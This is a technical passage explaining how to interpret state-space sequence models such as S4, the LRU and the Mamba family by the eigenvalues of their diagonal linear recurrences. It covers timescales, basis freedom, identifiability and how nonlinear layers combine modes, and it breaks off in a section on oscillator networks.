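# Interpreting state-space models through the modes of their diagonal linear recurrences

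## Linear recurrences, their modes, and the models built on them

State-space models are neural networks for sequences such as text, audio and sensor readings. They read a sequence one element at a time, and each element updates a state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The name comes from control theory, where engineers describe a physical system by a hidden state that changes under simple rules. In language modelling the main alternative is the Transformer, whose attention layers store every earlier token (a word or a piece of one) and compare the current token with all of them. This makes attention accurate but computationally demanding. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) treat the choice between the two as a question of how much to compress the context. Attention does not compress it at all, while a recurrent model compresses it into a state. The recurrent model therefore needs the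 same amount of computation at every step however long the input is, but its performance is limited by what the state has kept.

Most state-space models, unlike most other networks, update their state by a linear rule whose matrix is diagonal or nearly so. The state therefore splits into components that evolve separately, each governed by a single number that sets how fast it fades and whether it oscillates. Reading the model's parameters is a first step in finding out how long it can carry information forward, but it is much less clear how far these numbers explain what the model computes.

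### Splitting the recurrence

Take a state h_t of N numbers, an input x_t and an output y_t at step t:

h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

The N × N matrix A carries the old state forward, B writes the input into the state, and C reads the output from it. Start from a state of zero and substitute the first line into itself:

h_t = B x_t + A B x_(t-1) + A² B x_(t-2) + …

In the current state, an input from k steps ago is multiplied by A^k, so the powers of A determine the layer's memory. These powers are hard to interpret when A is a full matrix, because each step mixes every coordinate of the state with every other.

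Diagonalising A removes the leakage. Almost every square matrix factors as A = PΛP⁻¹, where Λ is diagonal and the columns of P are the eigenvectors of A. Multiply the recurrence from the left by P⁻¹ and write z_t = P⁻¹h_t for the same state in new coordinates:

P⁻¹h_t = P⁻¹(PΛP⁻¹) h_(t-1) + P⁻¹B x_t

z_t = Λ z_(t-1) + (P⁻¹B) x_t

y_t = (CP) z_t

Since Λ is diagonal, the middle line is really N separate equations, one per coordinate, each of the form

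z_t = λ z_(t-1) + b x_t

with its own λ and its own b. The number λ is an eigenvalue, the coordinate it multiplies is a mode, and the set of all the eigenvalues is the spectrum of the layer. The output adds the modes together, each times a readout coefficient c taken from CP. Feed in a single 1 followed by zeros, and the output k steps later is

K(k) = c_1 b_1 λ_1^k + c_2 b_2 λ_2^k + … + c_N b_N λ_N^k

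This response is the layer's kernel, in which mode n has weight c_n b_n. In *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe a diagonal layer as a collection of one-dimensional systems and note that the kernel depends on b and c only through their product.

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, prove that the systems (A, B, C) and (V⁻¹AV, V⁻¹B, CV) compute the same outputs for any invertible V. In floating-point arithmetic, however, this change of coordinates can introduce large errors. The matrix they cared most about, the HiPPO matrix, comes from a theory of how to summarise the history of a continuous signal, and its diagonalising matrix has entries that grow roughly as 2^(4N/3). For a state of 64 numbers that is more than 10^24, far too large for accurate floating-point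 computation. The modes exist, but each is enormous and the output depends on their cancelling almost exactly, so interpreting any one of them alone would be misleading.

A real matrix A can also have complex eigenvalues. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives the smallest example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which rotates the plane by a right angle and has eigenvalues i and −i. In a real system, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs like this one. Each pair of modes acts as one two-dimensional component that rotates as it shrinks, and implementations usually store one member of the pair and take the real part of the output.

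### Timescale and phase

Write an eigenvalue in polar form, λ = r·e^(iθ), where r = |λ| is its magnitude and θ its phase. After k steps with no further input the mode has shrunk by r^k and turned by the angle kθ. If r is below 1 the mode fades; above 1 it explodes. The timescale τ is the number of steps after which 1/e of the mode, about 37 per cent, remains. Solving r^τ = 1/e gives

τ = −1 / ln|λ|

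The half-life is τ·ln 2, about 0.69τ, and a mode with phase θ completes a turn every 2π/θ steps. Three examples:

| Eigenvalue | Timescale (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Left after 10 steps | Left after 50 | Left after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.98 at angle π/10 | 49.5 | 34 | 0.82, reversed | 0.36, reversed | 0.13 |

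When r is close to 1, the timescale is about 1/(1 − r) steps, so small differences in r make large differences in memory. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the memory about tenfold, and raising it to 0.999 lengthens it about tenfold again. For an illustration over 16,000 steps, Orvieto and colleagues use modes that lose 0.005 per cent per step, a timescale of 20,000 steps.

The third mode has a period of 20 steps. Suppose its readout coefficient is real, so that the output picks up r^k·cos(kθ). Five steps after an input, the mode has made a quarter turn and contributes nothing to the output, although 90 per cent of its magnitude remains. The contribution is −0.82 at ten steps and +0.67 at twenty. The magnitude measures how much of an input is left in the mode, while the phase and the readout coefficient together determine when it appears in the output. The response also depends on the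 spacing of inputs. Equal pulses that arrive every 20 steps build up to three times the size of a single pulse, while pulses every ten steps partly cancel and settle at about half the size of a single pulse.

A mode can have a long timescale without keeping a detailed memory, because its state is a single real or complex number that sums all recent inputs. Orvieto and colleagues calculate that, under random input, the variance of this sum settles at 1/(1 − |λ|²) times that of a single input. For λ = 0.99 this factor is about 50, so the sum is typically about 7 times the size of a single input. An input from 100 steps ago contributes 0.37 times its original size. That contribution is still in the sum, but nobody could recover it from that mode alone.

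### From a continuous rate to an eigenvalue per token

Many of these models do not store λ. They start from a differential equation, h′(t) = a·h(t) + b·x(t), in which a is a continuous decay rate, and convert it into a recurrence by choosing a step size Δ, the stretch of continuous time that passes between one element of the sequence and the next. Without input the solution over one step is multiplication by e^(Δa), and so

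λ = exp(Δa)

With a = −α + iω, the magnitude of λ is e^(−Δα), its phase is Δω, and the timescale is 1/(Δα) steps. Finding the timescale in tokens therefore requires both the rate and the step size. For example, a rate of −1 gives λ = 0.990 and a timescale of 100 steps when the step size is 0.01, but λ = 0.905 and a timescale of 10 steps when the step size is 0.1.

For audio, the step Δ corresponds to the time between samples. Gu and colleagues trained S4, the first of the models described below, on raw speech and tested it on recordings at half the sampling rate. By changing only Δ, without retraining, they got 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.3 per cent at the original rate. Text has no sampling rate, so Δ only scales the decay. Mamba computes a new Δ from each token, which makes Δ act as a gate.

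The exponential is one of several conversion rules. S4 used the bilinear rule, λ = (1 + Δa/2)/(1 − Δa/2). For Δa = −0.1, both rules give 0.905. For Δa = −3, the exponential gives 0.05 but the bilinear rule gives −0.2, so the mode flips sign at every step. Gu and colleagues compared the rules for diagonal models and found little difference in accuracy.

The rule also sets how strongly an input enters the mode. The zero-order hold, which textbooks pair with the exponential, treats the input as constant between samples and replaces b by b(e^(Δa) − 1)/a. The Mamba paper states this formula, but Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that the released code of Mamba and Mamba-2 uses the simpler Δb. Anyone reading modes off these models will get the same eigenvalues from either formula but different input coefficients. For a rate of −10 and a step of 0.1, the code's coefficient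 is 0.1b, while the paper's formula gives 0.063b.

### Where the nonlinear parts sit

A classical recurrent network applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to its whole state at every step, so no change of coordinates can separate the state into modes. State-space models keep the recurrence linear and apply nonlinear functions outside it. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025), a theoretical study of how such models train, describes an S4 layer as a linear state-space part followed by a nonlinear function at each position and then a linear map. A layer with H features runs H independent recurrences, and only the linear map afterwards mixes them. A stack of such layers is nonlinear as a whole, much like a convolutional network.

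Orvieto and colleagues tested how making the recurrence linear affects accuracy by putting an ordinary tanh recurrence into a deep network and then removing the tanh. Accuracy rose from 43.9 to 50.4 per cent on ListOps, a task of evaluating long nested expressions, and from 69.9 to 72.2 per cent on classifying images pixel by pixel. The network still had nonlinear blocks between its layers, so the result is not evidence for using a linear recurrence alone.

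Mamba brings the nonlinearity closer to the recurrence. Its block applies an activation function to the input before the recurrence and multiplies the output by a gate after it. The step size, B and C are also functions of the current token. If their values are held fixed at those computed for a given text, the recurrence is linear and splits into modes as before, but changing a token changes the eigenvalues.

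In all of these designs, a mode beyond the first layer receives features that earlier layers have computed, so "an input from 50 steps ago" may itself summarise a lot of text. Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger (2024), in *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, call the operations around the recurrence its scaffolding, and acknowledge that designers mostly choose whichever scaffolding performs best, without much understanding of why.

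### What each family exposes

S4, from 2021, starts from the HiPPO matrix. Because that matrix is hard to diagonalise, Gu and colleagues rewrote it as a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction built from two vectors, and trained those pieces. The correction shifts the eigenvalues away from the diagonal entries, so finding S4's modes requires computing the eigenvalues. S4 drew attention for its results on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 steps. It averaged about 86 per cent, while Transformer variants stayed below 60. It was also the first model to solve Path-X, a task that involves deciding whether a path connects two markers in an image fed in as 16,384 successive pixels.

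Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022), in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*, removed the low-rank correction and matched S4's performance with only the diagonal part. Gu and colleagues then showed that this works for the HiPPO matrix in particular because, without the correction, it produces the same kernel as the state size approaches infinity. They also simplified the model into S4D, where each continuous rate is a trained parameter with real and imaginary parts. The usual version passes the real part through a negative exponential, which guarantees that the mode decays.

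The linear recurrent unit (LRU) of Orvieto and colleagues does not start from a continuous system. Its eigenvalues are written as exp(−exp(ν) + iθ), with ν and θ trained, so each mode's timescale of exp(−ν) steps and phase of θ can be read directly from the parameters. The LRU also multiplies each mode's input by a trained factor that starts at √(1 − |λ|²), which offsets the build-up under random input worked out above. It averaged 86.3 per cent on the Long Range Arena, level with S4, which is fair evidence that S4's more elaborate construction was not the reason S4 performed well.

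S4, S4D and the LRU are time-invariant, meaning they apply the same recurrence at every step. Mamba is selective, meaning its recurrence changes with the input. Each channel has N continuous rates, real and negative by default, and the eigenvalue of mode n at token t is exp(Δ_t·a_n), where Δ_t is computed from the token. This eigenvalue always lies between 0 and 1, so no mode oscillates. Gu and Dao supported the change with a copying task in which the tokens to reproduce lie at irregular distances. A plain S4 layer reached 18 per cent accuracy, and the selective version of the same layer reached 97 per cent. Selectivity leaves an interpreter without a fixed kernel to inspect. How much of an input survives in a mode is given by its gain, the product of all the eigenvalues between the input's position and the present one, which depends on the text in between.

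Mamba-2 has far fewer eigenvalues than Mamba. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) group channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and give each head a single decay per token, which all its state coordinates share. A Mamba layer of 4,096 channels with 16 rates each has 65,536 eigenvalues at every token, while a Mamba-2 layer of the same width with heads of 64 has 64. Dao and Gu describe this as a slight loss of expressive power in return for much faster training. It also leaves far fewer eigenvalues to interpret, but because all the eigenvalues in a head are equal, the head's whole state decays at the same rate and the recurrence is diagonal in every basis, so it no longer distinguishes any particular coordinates within the head.

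Mamba-3 keeps one decay per head and adds rotation to track changing discrete states, which positive real eigenvalues handle badly. Lahoti and colleagues divide the state into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair at every token by an angle that depends partly on the token. This makes the modes complex again, and those within a head share a magnitude but differ in phase. They implement this by applying the accumulated rotations to B and C, in the same way that many Transformers encode position. Mamba-3 also adds the previous token's input to the state along with the current one, so each mode receives a weighted combination of the two at each step.

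Time-invariant models are now mainly of historical interest, though theorists still study them because they are easy to analyze. Large language models in 2026 use hybrids, which alternate selective layers with other kinds. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family built mostly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks), with a small number of attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a member of this family with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on a version of that model adapted to Welsh and British material, confirms the mix of layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the same architecture to 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. A 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026 also uses Mamba-2 layers, according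 to Kahawatungu's news report *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*.

Lahoti and colleagues name Gated DeltaNet as a second layer that large hybrid models have adopted. Its state matrix is not diagonal, so the decomposition above does not apply to it directly. Mamba-3, which Lahoti and colleagues introduce, is newer, and their main comparisons use models with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Capacity, use and meaning

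If an analyst finds a mode with eigenvalue 0.99 in a trained layer and concludes that the model remembers something for about a hundred tokens, the analyst is making three claims that need different evidence.

The claim about capacity, that the mode can hold information for that long, follows from arithmetic. The calculation requires only the weights in a time-invariant model, but a selective model also requires the step sizes that a particular text produces. Amo Alonso and colleagues state the general principle that long-range memory needs eigenvalues inside the unit circle (magnitude below 1) but very close to it.

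The claim about use is that the model's output depends on what the mode holds. A mode with a readout coefficient of zero keeps its full timescale but has no influence on the output. Even with a nonzero coefficient, the output may not depend on the mode, because another mode may cancel it, a later layer may not use it, or another part of the network may supply the same information. The last case is plausible in hybrids. NVIDIA says that in Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mamba layers make long contexts efficient to process while attention layers preserve precise recall. This is a designer's account of intent and not a measurement, but if it is right, a slow Mamba-2 head may contribute little to retrieving facts from far back in the context. Establishing use requires removing or altering the mode in a running model and observing what changes.

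A model can have long timescales without learning to use them. On Path-X, Orvieto and colleagues initialized an LRU with eigenvalues near the unit circle and phases spread over the whole circle. It began to fit the training data but stayed at chance on the test set. Restricting the initial phases to a narrow range, while keeping the long timescales, raised test accuracy to 94.2 per cent.

The other result is for selective models. Amo Alonso and colleagues found that Mamba's recurrence averaged 66.6 per cent on the Long Range Arena, against 85 to 88 for the time-invariant models. They tried to improve it by forcing its eigenvalues closer to the unit circle, but performance got considerably worse, and some models learned nothing useful. They don't explain why. The change may well have disturbed training as well as memory, and the selective models were their own implementations, so the experiment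 does not prove that the extra capacity went unused. It is still evidence against assuming that a longer timescale means better memory.

The claim about meaning is that the mode stands for a property one can name, such as whether a quotation is open or how far back the last full stop was. This requires more than the model using the mode. The mode's value has to follow the named property across many inputs, and changing the value has to change the model's behaviour as a change in the property would. There is no general reason to expect this, since B can mix many features into one mode, and in Mamba-2 the recurrence does not single out coordinates to name. The structure Gu and colleagues found in S4 on Path-X was in its kernels. First-layer kernels gathered features from a few neighbouring rows of the image, and last-layer kernels spanned all 16,384 pixels at various spatial frequencies. Each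 kernel is a weighted sum over all the modes of its channel, so a good description of the kernel need not assign a role to any single mode.

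## What a layer's behaviour fixes about its modes

Two versions of a linear layer can give the same output for every input but have different matrices and state values. A property that differs between the two versions can't explain what the layer does. In a time-invariant layer, the eigenvalues and mode weights are usually the same in both versions, but the sizes of the state's activations can differ. Selective layers need a separate argument.

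### Changing the basis

Take any invertible N × N matrix K and store h̃ = Kh in place of h. The matrices then become

Ã = KAK⁻¹, B̃ = KB, C̃ = CK⁻¹

and the outputs stay the same, as Gu, Goel and Ré proved, because in the kernel every K meets its inverse:

C̃Ã^k B̃ = CK⁻¹ (KAK⁻¹)^k KB = CA^k B

Diagonalising A is one such change of basis, and moving to the ring-shaped basis proposed for S4D is another. For example, if two modes have eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a matrix with 0.985 in both diagonal entries and 0.005 (up to sign) in the off-diagonal entries. Someone who read only the diagonal would report two components, each with a timescale of 66 steps, but the layer still has one mode with a timescale of 99.5 steps and another with 49.5.

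Parnichkun, Massaroli and colleagues (2024), in *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models*, count how many of a layer's parameters are redundant. With one input, one output and a state of n numbers, a full matrix layer has n² + 2n + 1 parameters, including one for a direct path from input to output, but 2n + 1 numbers are enough to specify any stable function that such a layer can compute. The surplus of n² equals the number of entries in K. Their argument uses the transfer function, a ratio of two polynomials that encodes the whole kernel and whose coefficients stay the same under any change of basis. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023), on turning trained convolutions into compact recurrences, states the same lemma.

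This freedom arises whenever engineers estimate a system from recordings of its output. Shin, Lu and Zavala (2020) note in *Unifying Theorems for Subspace Identification and Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that multiplying any solution for the hidden states by an invertible matrix gives another solution. They therefore aim to recover the system only up to such a change.

### Why the diagonal form is nearly unique

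When a diagonal layer's eigenvalues are distinct and its mode weights are all non-zero, the layer does not allow every K, so its modes are less arbitrary than other coordinates.

The proof starts from a classical theorem about minimal systems, which use as few state coordinates as their behaviour allows. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as minimal if it is controllable (inputs can push the state in every direction) and observable (every direction of the state eventually affects the output). It proves that two minimal systems with the same behaviour differ only by a change of state coordinates, given by an invertible matrix T. *Quantum Hamiltonian Identifiability via a Similarity Transformation Approach and Beyond* (2018) calls the noiseless case Kalman's algebraic equivalence theorem. A diagonal layer with one input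 and one output is minimal exactly when its eigenvalues are distinct and no b or c is zero.

Now suppose that two such diagonal layers, with eigenvalue matrices Λ and Λ′, compute the same function. Then Λ′ = T⁻¹ΛT, or ΛT = TΛ′. Compare the entries in row i and column j:

λ_i T_ij = T_ij λ′_j

T_ij can be non-zero only where λ_i = λ′_j. The eigenvalues are distinct, so each row and column of T has a single non-zero entry, and T can only reorder and rescale the modes. If it divides b by s, it multiplies c by s, so the mode weight w = cb stays the same. The kernel, the sum of w_n λ_n^k over the modes, therefore determines every eigenvalue and weight. In the transfer function, each mode appears as a separate fraction, w_n / (z − λ_n).

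One can recover the modes by hand. Suppose a two-mode layer's kernel K, its response to a single 1, begins 0, 0.01, 0.0197, 0.029107. Any two-mode kernel satisfies K(k+2) = pK(k+1) − qK(k), where p is the sum of the eigenvalues and q their product. The first three values give p = 1.97, and the fourth then gives q = 0.9702, so the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.98. Matching the first two values of the kernel gives their weights, 1 and −1. For N modes, the first 2N values of the kernel suffice, at least in exact arithmetic.

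The behaviour does not fix the order of the modes. The number in "mode 7" is only a storage position, so mode 7 in one training run has no special relation to mode 7 in another. The behaviour also does not fix the sign of a phase in implementations that store one member of each complex pair and take the real part of the output, because swapping an eigenvalue and its weight for their complex conjugates leaves that output unchanged. Models that store a continuous rate and a step size have a further redundancy, since halving every rate and doubling the step size gives the same eigenvalues, and adjusting b or c compensates for any change in the input coefficients.

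A mode can be rescaled without changing the layer's output, so the size of its activation is arbitrary. If two modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.99 and b = 1 receive random input of unit variance, their typical sizes are 2.3 and 7.1, and the slow mode looks three times as active. Multiplying each mode's input by √(1 − |λ|²), the factor the LRU uses at initialisation, and dividing its readout coefficient by the same factor gives both modes a typical size of 1 and leaves the output unchanged. A ranking of modes by activation therefore mostly reflects the choice of scale. The contribution c_n z_n, the activation times its readout coefficient, does not depend on scale and can be compared fairly across modes. Rescaling changes a mode's activation over time only by a constant factor, so it is also legitimate to test whether the activation follows some property of the text. For a complex mode, that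 factor may be complex and rotate the activation by a fixed angle, so the real and imaginary parts have no separate meaning.

A layer that is already linear, with distinct eigenvalues and non-zero weights, has only one diagonal description, apart from the order and scale of the coordinates, although using diagonal coordinates is itself a choice. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025), which builds linear approximations of nonlinear recurrent networks, warns that without further structure diagonal reductions are "model choices rather than truths". The warning is fair for those approximations, because a different choice of features produces different matrices.

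A unique description may still be hard to interpret. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) fit a linear model to the way activations change from layer to layer in a Transformer. They prove that the fitted model's eigenvalues can be recovered from data, apart from their order, if the chosen features meet certain conditions. They then tested the modes on indirect-object identification, where a language model must finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to". The modes predicted the effects of ablation (removing part of the computation) better than random directions did, but worse than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". Their modes run across the depth of a Transformer and come from a fit, so the result carries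 over to state-space models only by analogy, but it is still a good reason not to treat uniqueness as evidence of meaning.

### The weights decide which lag matters

The small kernel recovered above, K(k) = 0.99^k − 0.98^k, also shows what a list of eigenvalues leaves out. Each mode alone is largest at lag 0, immediately after the input, and fades from there. At lag 0 the two cancel exactly. The faster mode then dies away first and uncovers the slower one, so the response rises for dozens of steps before it falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

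(0.99/0.98)^k = ln 0.98 / ln 0.99 ≈ 2.01

and so k ≈ 69, where the response is about 0.25. Neither timescale, 49.5 steps or 99.5, gives this lag. Other weights on the same two eigenvalues produce quite different kernels:

| Weights of 0.99 and 0.98 | Lag 0 | Lag 10 | Lag 69 | Lag 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

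Changing the weights on the layer's two modes changes how strongly it responds to each input but leaves its spectrum the same. With weights of 1 and 1, the layer responds most to the current input. With 1 and −0.5, it responds almost equally to the last ten inputs. With 1 and −1, it does not respond to the current input and responds most to the input from about 69 steps earlier.

The spectrum does determine the shape of the tail. After enough steps, the kernel decays at the rate of the slowest mode with a non-zero weight. By lag 200, the three kernels in the table have nearly converged. The principle from Amo Alonso and colleagues that long-range memory requires eigenvalues close to the unit circle therefore needs two qualifications. One slow mode is enough to give a kernel a long tail, whatever the other eigenvalues are, and a slow mode contributes nothing if its weight is zero.

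### Where the reading breaks

**Unwritten and unread modes.** A mode has no effect on the layer's output if its input coefficient b or its readout coefficient is zero. Changing its eigenvalue from 0.999 to 0.5 leaves the layer's function unchanged. The eigenvalue is still in the parameter file, so a histogram of timescales may include modes that do nothing.

A mode with a small weight can still contribute a lot to the output, because its contribution also depends on its eigenvalue. Under random input of unit variance, the contribution has a typical size of |w|/√(1 − |λ|²). A mode with weight 0.1 and eigenvalue 0.999 therefore contributes about 2.2, while one with weight 1 and eigenvalue 0.5 contributes about 1.2, because the slower mode adds up far more inputs. Control theorists use a more general measure, Hankel singular values, to rank directions in the state by how strongly inputs drive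 them and how strongly they affect the output.

**Nearly equal eigenvalues.** A layer with eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.989 and weights of 1,000 and −1,000 has two modes that largely cancel. At lag 95, near the peak of the kernel, they contribute 385 and −350, giving an output of 35. Removing either mode would make the output about ten times larger in magnitude, though neither has a separate function in any useful sense. A second layer, with eigenvalues of 0.9905 and 0.9885 and weights of 500 and −500, has a kernel within about 1 per cent of this one over the first 300 lags. The two layers can still be distinguished by their behaviour in principle, but perhaps not with finite data or rounded arithmetic.

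The behaviour of a minimal layer fixes the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the eigenvalues (for two modes, the p and q used above). Bryutkin and colleagues show that the map from eigenvalues to coefficients multiplies volumes by the product of all the gaps |λ_i − λ_j|. If a gap is small, recovering the eigenvalues from the coefficients greatly magnifies errors. For the pair 0.99 and 0.989, adding one millionth to q turns two real eigenvalues into a complex pair. An analyst would then describe the layer as oscillating, although its kernel had hardly changed. When eigenvalues are close together, it is safer to describe the combined kernel of their modes than to interpret each mode separately.

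If two coordinates of a diagonal layer have exactly the same eigenvalue λ, together they contribute (w_1 + w_2)λ^k to the kernel. The layer's behaviour fixes only the sum of the weights, so 0.5 and 0.5 describe it as well as 5 and −4 do. This follows from the derivation above, because T may freely mix coordinates when λ_i = λ′_j for several pairs of them.

If a non-diagonal matrix has a repeated eigenvalue λ and one coordinate feeds the other, the kernel contains the term kλ^(k−1), which rises before it decays. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) derives the continuous version for a critically damped oscillator, one with just enough friction to stop it swinging. Its response contains a decaying exponential multiplied by time. Parnichkun and colleagues point out that a diagonal layer cannot represent such a term, and they count this as a limit on what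 it can express. A diagonal layer can approximate the term, but only with large weights that cancel. The pair with weights of ±1,000, for example, is nearly k × 0.9895^(k−1). If a diagonal layer learned such a kernel, its modes would be very hard to interpret one at a time.

Repeating an eigenvalue is less wasteful when a layer has several inputs and outputs. Amo Alonso and colleagues note that S4 and S4D run a separate system for each channel, while the LRU and S5 (a successor to S4D) feed all channels into one shared system. In a shared system, b_n is a row of input coefficients, c_n is a column of readout coefficients, and the mode weight is the matrix c_n b_n. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the behaviour fixes, up to scale, which combination of input features enters each mode and which combination of outputs the mode affects. If coordinates share an eigenvalue, their matrices add, and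 the behaviour fixes only the sum. *Identification with Orthogonal Basis Functions* (2025) proves that a system with m inputs, p outputs and κ distinct eigenvalues needs at most κ·min(m, p) state coordinates. Several coordinates with the same eigenvalue can therefore all be necessary, even though the behaviour does not fix their individual matrices.

### Selective layers

In a selective layer, an input at position s contributes to the output at position t through a sum over modes. Each mode's term is the product of the readout coefficient at t, the gain between s and t, and the input coefficient at s. On a single text, these contributions do not determine even the eigenvalues, because the change of basis may vary from token to token. For example, if a mode has eigenvalue 0.9 throughout, multiplying its state at each step t by 0.9^(−t) changes the eigenvalue to 1, so the mode appears never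 to decay. The outputs stay the same because the input coefficient grows at every step and the readout coefficient shrinks to match.

The architecture rules out this trick. A Mamba layer computes its eigenvalues, B and C by the same formula at every position, from the features at that position (which a short convolution may have blended with the last few tokens). A scale factor s_t would multiply the eigenvalue by s_t/s_(t−1), which in general also depends on the previous position's features, so the layer cannot produce it unless the scale is constant. The eigenvalues of a selective model are therefore meaningful as parts of a rule that has to work on every text, even though no single text would determine them.

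#### Mamba

In Mamba each channel has its own rates, but all channels share B and C, as Dao and Gu point out. If the rates within a channel are distinct, again only the order and scale of the coordinates are free, and sharing B and C restricts these further. Rescaling coordinate 3 in one channel would require changing B's third entry, which would rescale coordinate 3 in every other channel too. A layer with 4,096 channels and 16 rates per channel therefore has 16 free scale factors, whereas separate systems would have 65,536. Any reordering must also be the same in all channels.

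This allows some comparisons that S4D does not. The same function of the text writes coordinate 3 of every channel, so its activations in two channels are in the same units. Coordinates 3 and 5 of a single channel are in the same units only after each is multiplied by its readout coefficient. Even then, comparing activations doesn't show how much each channel matters to the model, because a gate and an output matrix follow the recurrence.

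#### Mamba-2

A Mamba-2 head is the extreme case of repeated eigenvalues. All its coordinates share the eigenvalue α_t, so a change of basis by any invertible matrix K leaves the transition matrix the same: K(α_t I)K⁻¹ = α_t I. Liang and Song describe this geometrically, as a state that changes in size but keeps its direction between inputs. The contribution of position s to position t depends on the gain and on the dot product of C_t and B_s, which is a sum of products over the coordinates. The head's behaviour determines this sum but not its individual terms. With 128 coordinates, K has 16,384 free entries. The recurrence determines only one modal quantity, the gain of the head as a whole.

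The steps that produce B and C are more restrictive. By default, Dao and Gu pass each entry of B and C through SiLU, the function x/(1 + e^(−x)). Lahoti and colleagues note that the short convolutions in such models often act on B and C as well as the main input.

The convolution in a Mamba-2 layer gives each coordinate its own short filter over the last few tokens. One projection followed by one filter generally cannot produce a mixture of two coordinates with different filters, so such a mixture could not be a coordinate of another Mamba-2 layer. The convolution alone therefore determines the coordinates up to order and scale, unless some of their filters are proportional to each other.

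SiLU also fixes the scale of the coordinates. It maps 1 to 0.73 and 2 to 1.76, so doubling the input does not double the output, and no rescaling of the weights before it has the same effect as rescaling its output. Together, the two steps leave only the order of the coordinates free.

*Transformers to SSMs* (2024) describes a modified Mamba-2 block without the activation after the convolution. If that activation was the only nonlinearity on B and C, any preferred coordinates in the modified block would come from the convolution filters alone, and the layer's behaviour would again leave their scale undetermined.

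A standard Mamba-2 head gets its preferred coordinates from the way it writes and reads its state. These coordinates resemble the neurons of an ordinary network, whose activation function also acts on one coordinate at a time. None of them has its own timescale. The algebra also doesn't guarantee that training makes any of them represent a property we can name, since the output still depends only on the dot product.

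#### Mamba-3

Mamba-3 drops the short convolution and its activation, which gave Mamba-2 its preferred coordinates. Its recurrence rotates pairs of coordinates, which also restricts the choice of basis, but less strongly. A change of basis K that keeps this form has to commute with the rotations. If the pairs turn by different angles on at least some tokens, K cannot mix one pair with another. (Opposite angles don't count as different, for the same reason that the sign of a phase was free above.) Within a pair, K can only rotate and rescale. For a state of 128 coordinates, K therefore has 128 free numbers, compared with 16,384 for a recurrence without rotation.

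The recurrence therefore determines the pairs but not the two axes within each pair. Mamba-3 also normalises B and C to a standard overall length and then adds trained biases. Neither operation favours particular axes, because a rotation preserves length and a rotated bias is just another bias. If the normalisation also has a trained factor for each coordinate, unequal factors within a pair would favour its axes.

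Anyone who records Mamba-3's state needs to know which coordinates the code uses. The efficient implementation applies the rotations to B and C, so the state it stores only decays between inputs. The recorded values would not show oscillation, even in a head whose modes rotate by a large angle at every token.

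## How the readout and the nonlinearity combine modes

Modes stay separate only inside the recurrence. The readout then adds them together, and a nonlinear function multiplies them with one another, so even a single layer's output depends on combinations of modes.

### The path through a block

*It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models* (2022) describes the standard S4 block, which normalises its input, applies the recurrence and then a GELU nonlinearity, and adds the original input to the result. A small Transformer-style feed-forward network follows.

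Take one channel with two real modes, z_1 and z_2. The readout forms y = c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2, and GELU receives only this sum. GELU multiplies y by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y. Its power series is

GELU(y) = 0.5y + 0.40y² − 0.07y⁴ + …

The linear term passes the modes on separately, but the quadratic term does not:

y² = c_1² z_1² + 2c_1 c_2 z_1 z_2 + c_2² z_2²

The middle term is an interaction between the two modes, and its size depends on both readout coefficients. It also has its own timescale and frequencies. After a single input, the product of two modes with timescales of 100 and 50 steps decays with a timescale of about 33 steps. If the modes oscillate with periods of 20 and 25 steps, their product has components with periods of about 11 and 100 steps, from the sum and difference of the two frequencies. The next layer can therefore receive a 100-step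 oscillation that matches no eigenvalue in the layer before it.

Interactions also let a layer compare inputs from different times. Suppose inputs u and v arrived j and k steps ago, so that y = K(j)u + K(k)v, where K is the channel's kernel. The square of y contains the term 2K(j)K(k)uv, which no linear layer can compute. If the kernel has the same sign at both lags, this term is positive when u and v have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

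Some blocks multiply features more directly. The model in *Oscillatory State-Space Models* (2024) applies a gated linear unit after GELU, which multiplies one linear combination of the features by the sigmoid of another.

### A ring of oscillators

In *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks*, Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) try to write this whole path as one formula. They start from a network of N oscillators on a ring, each responding to the sines of its phase differences from the others. Such networks usually have no exact solution. Shikder and colleagues let the phases ψ be complex numbers and add a matching imaginary cosine term. The substitution x = e^(iψ) then turns the network into a linear system, x′ = Kx, where the matrix K contains the strengths and phase lags of the connections.

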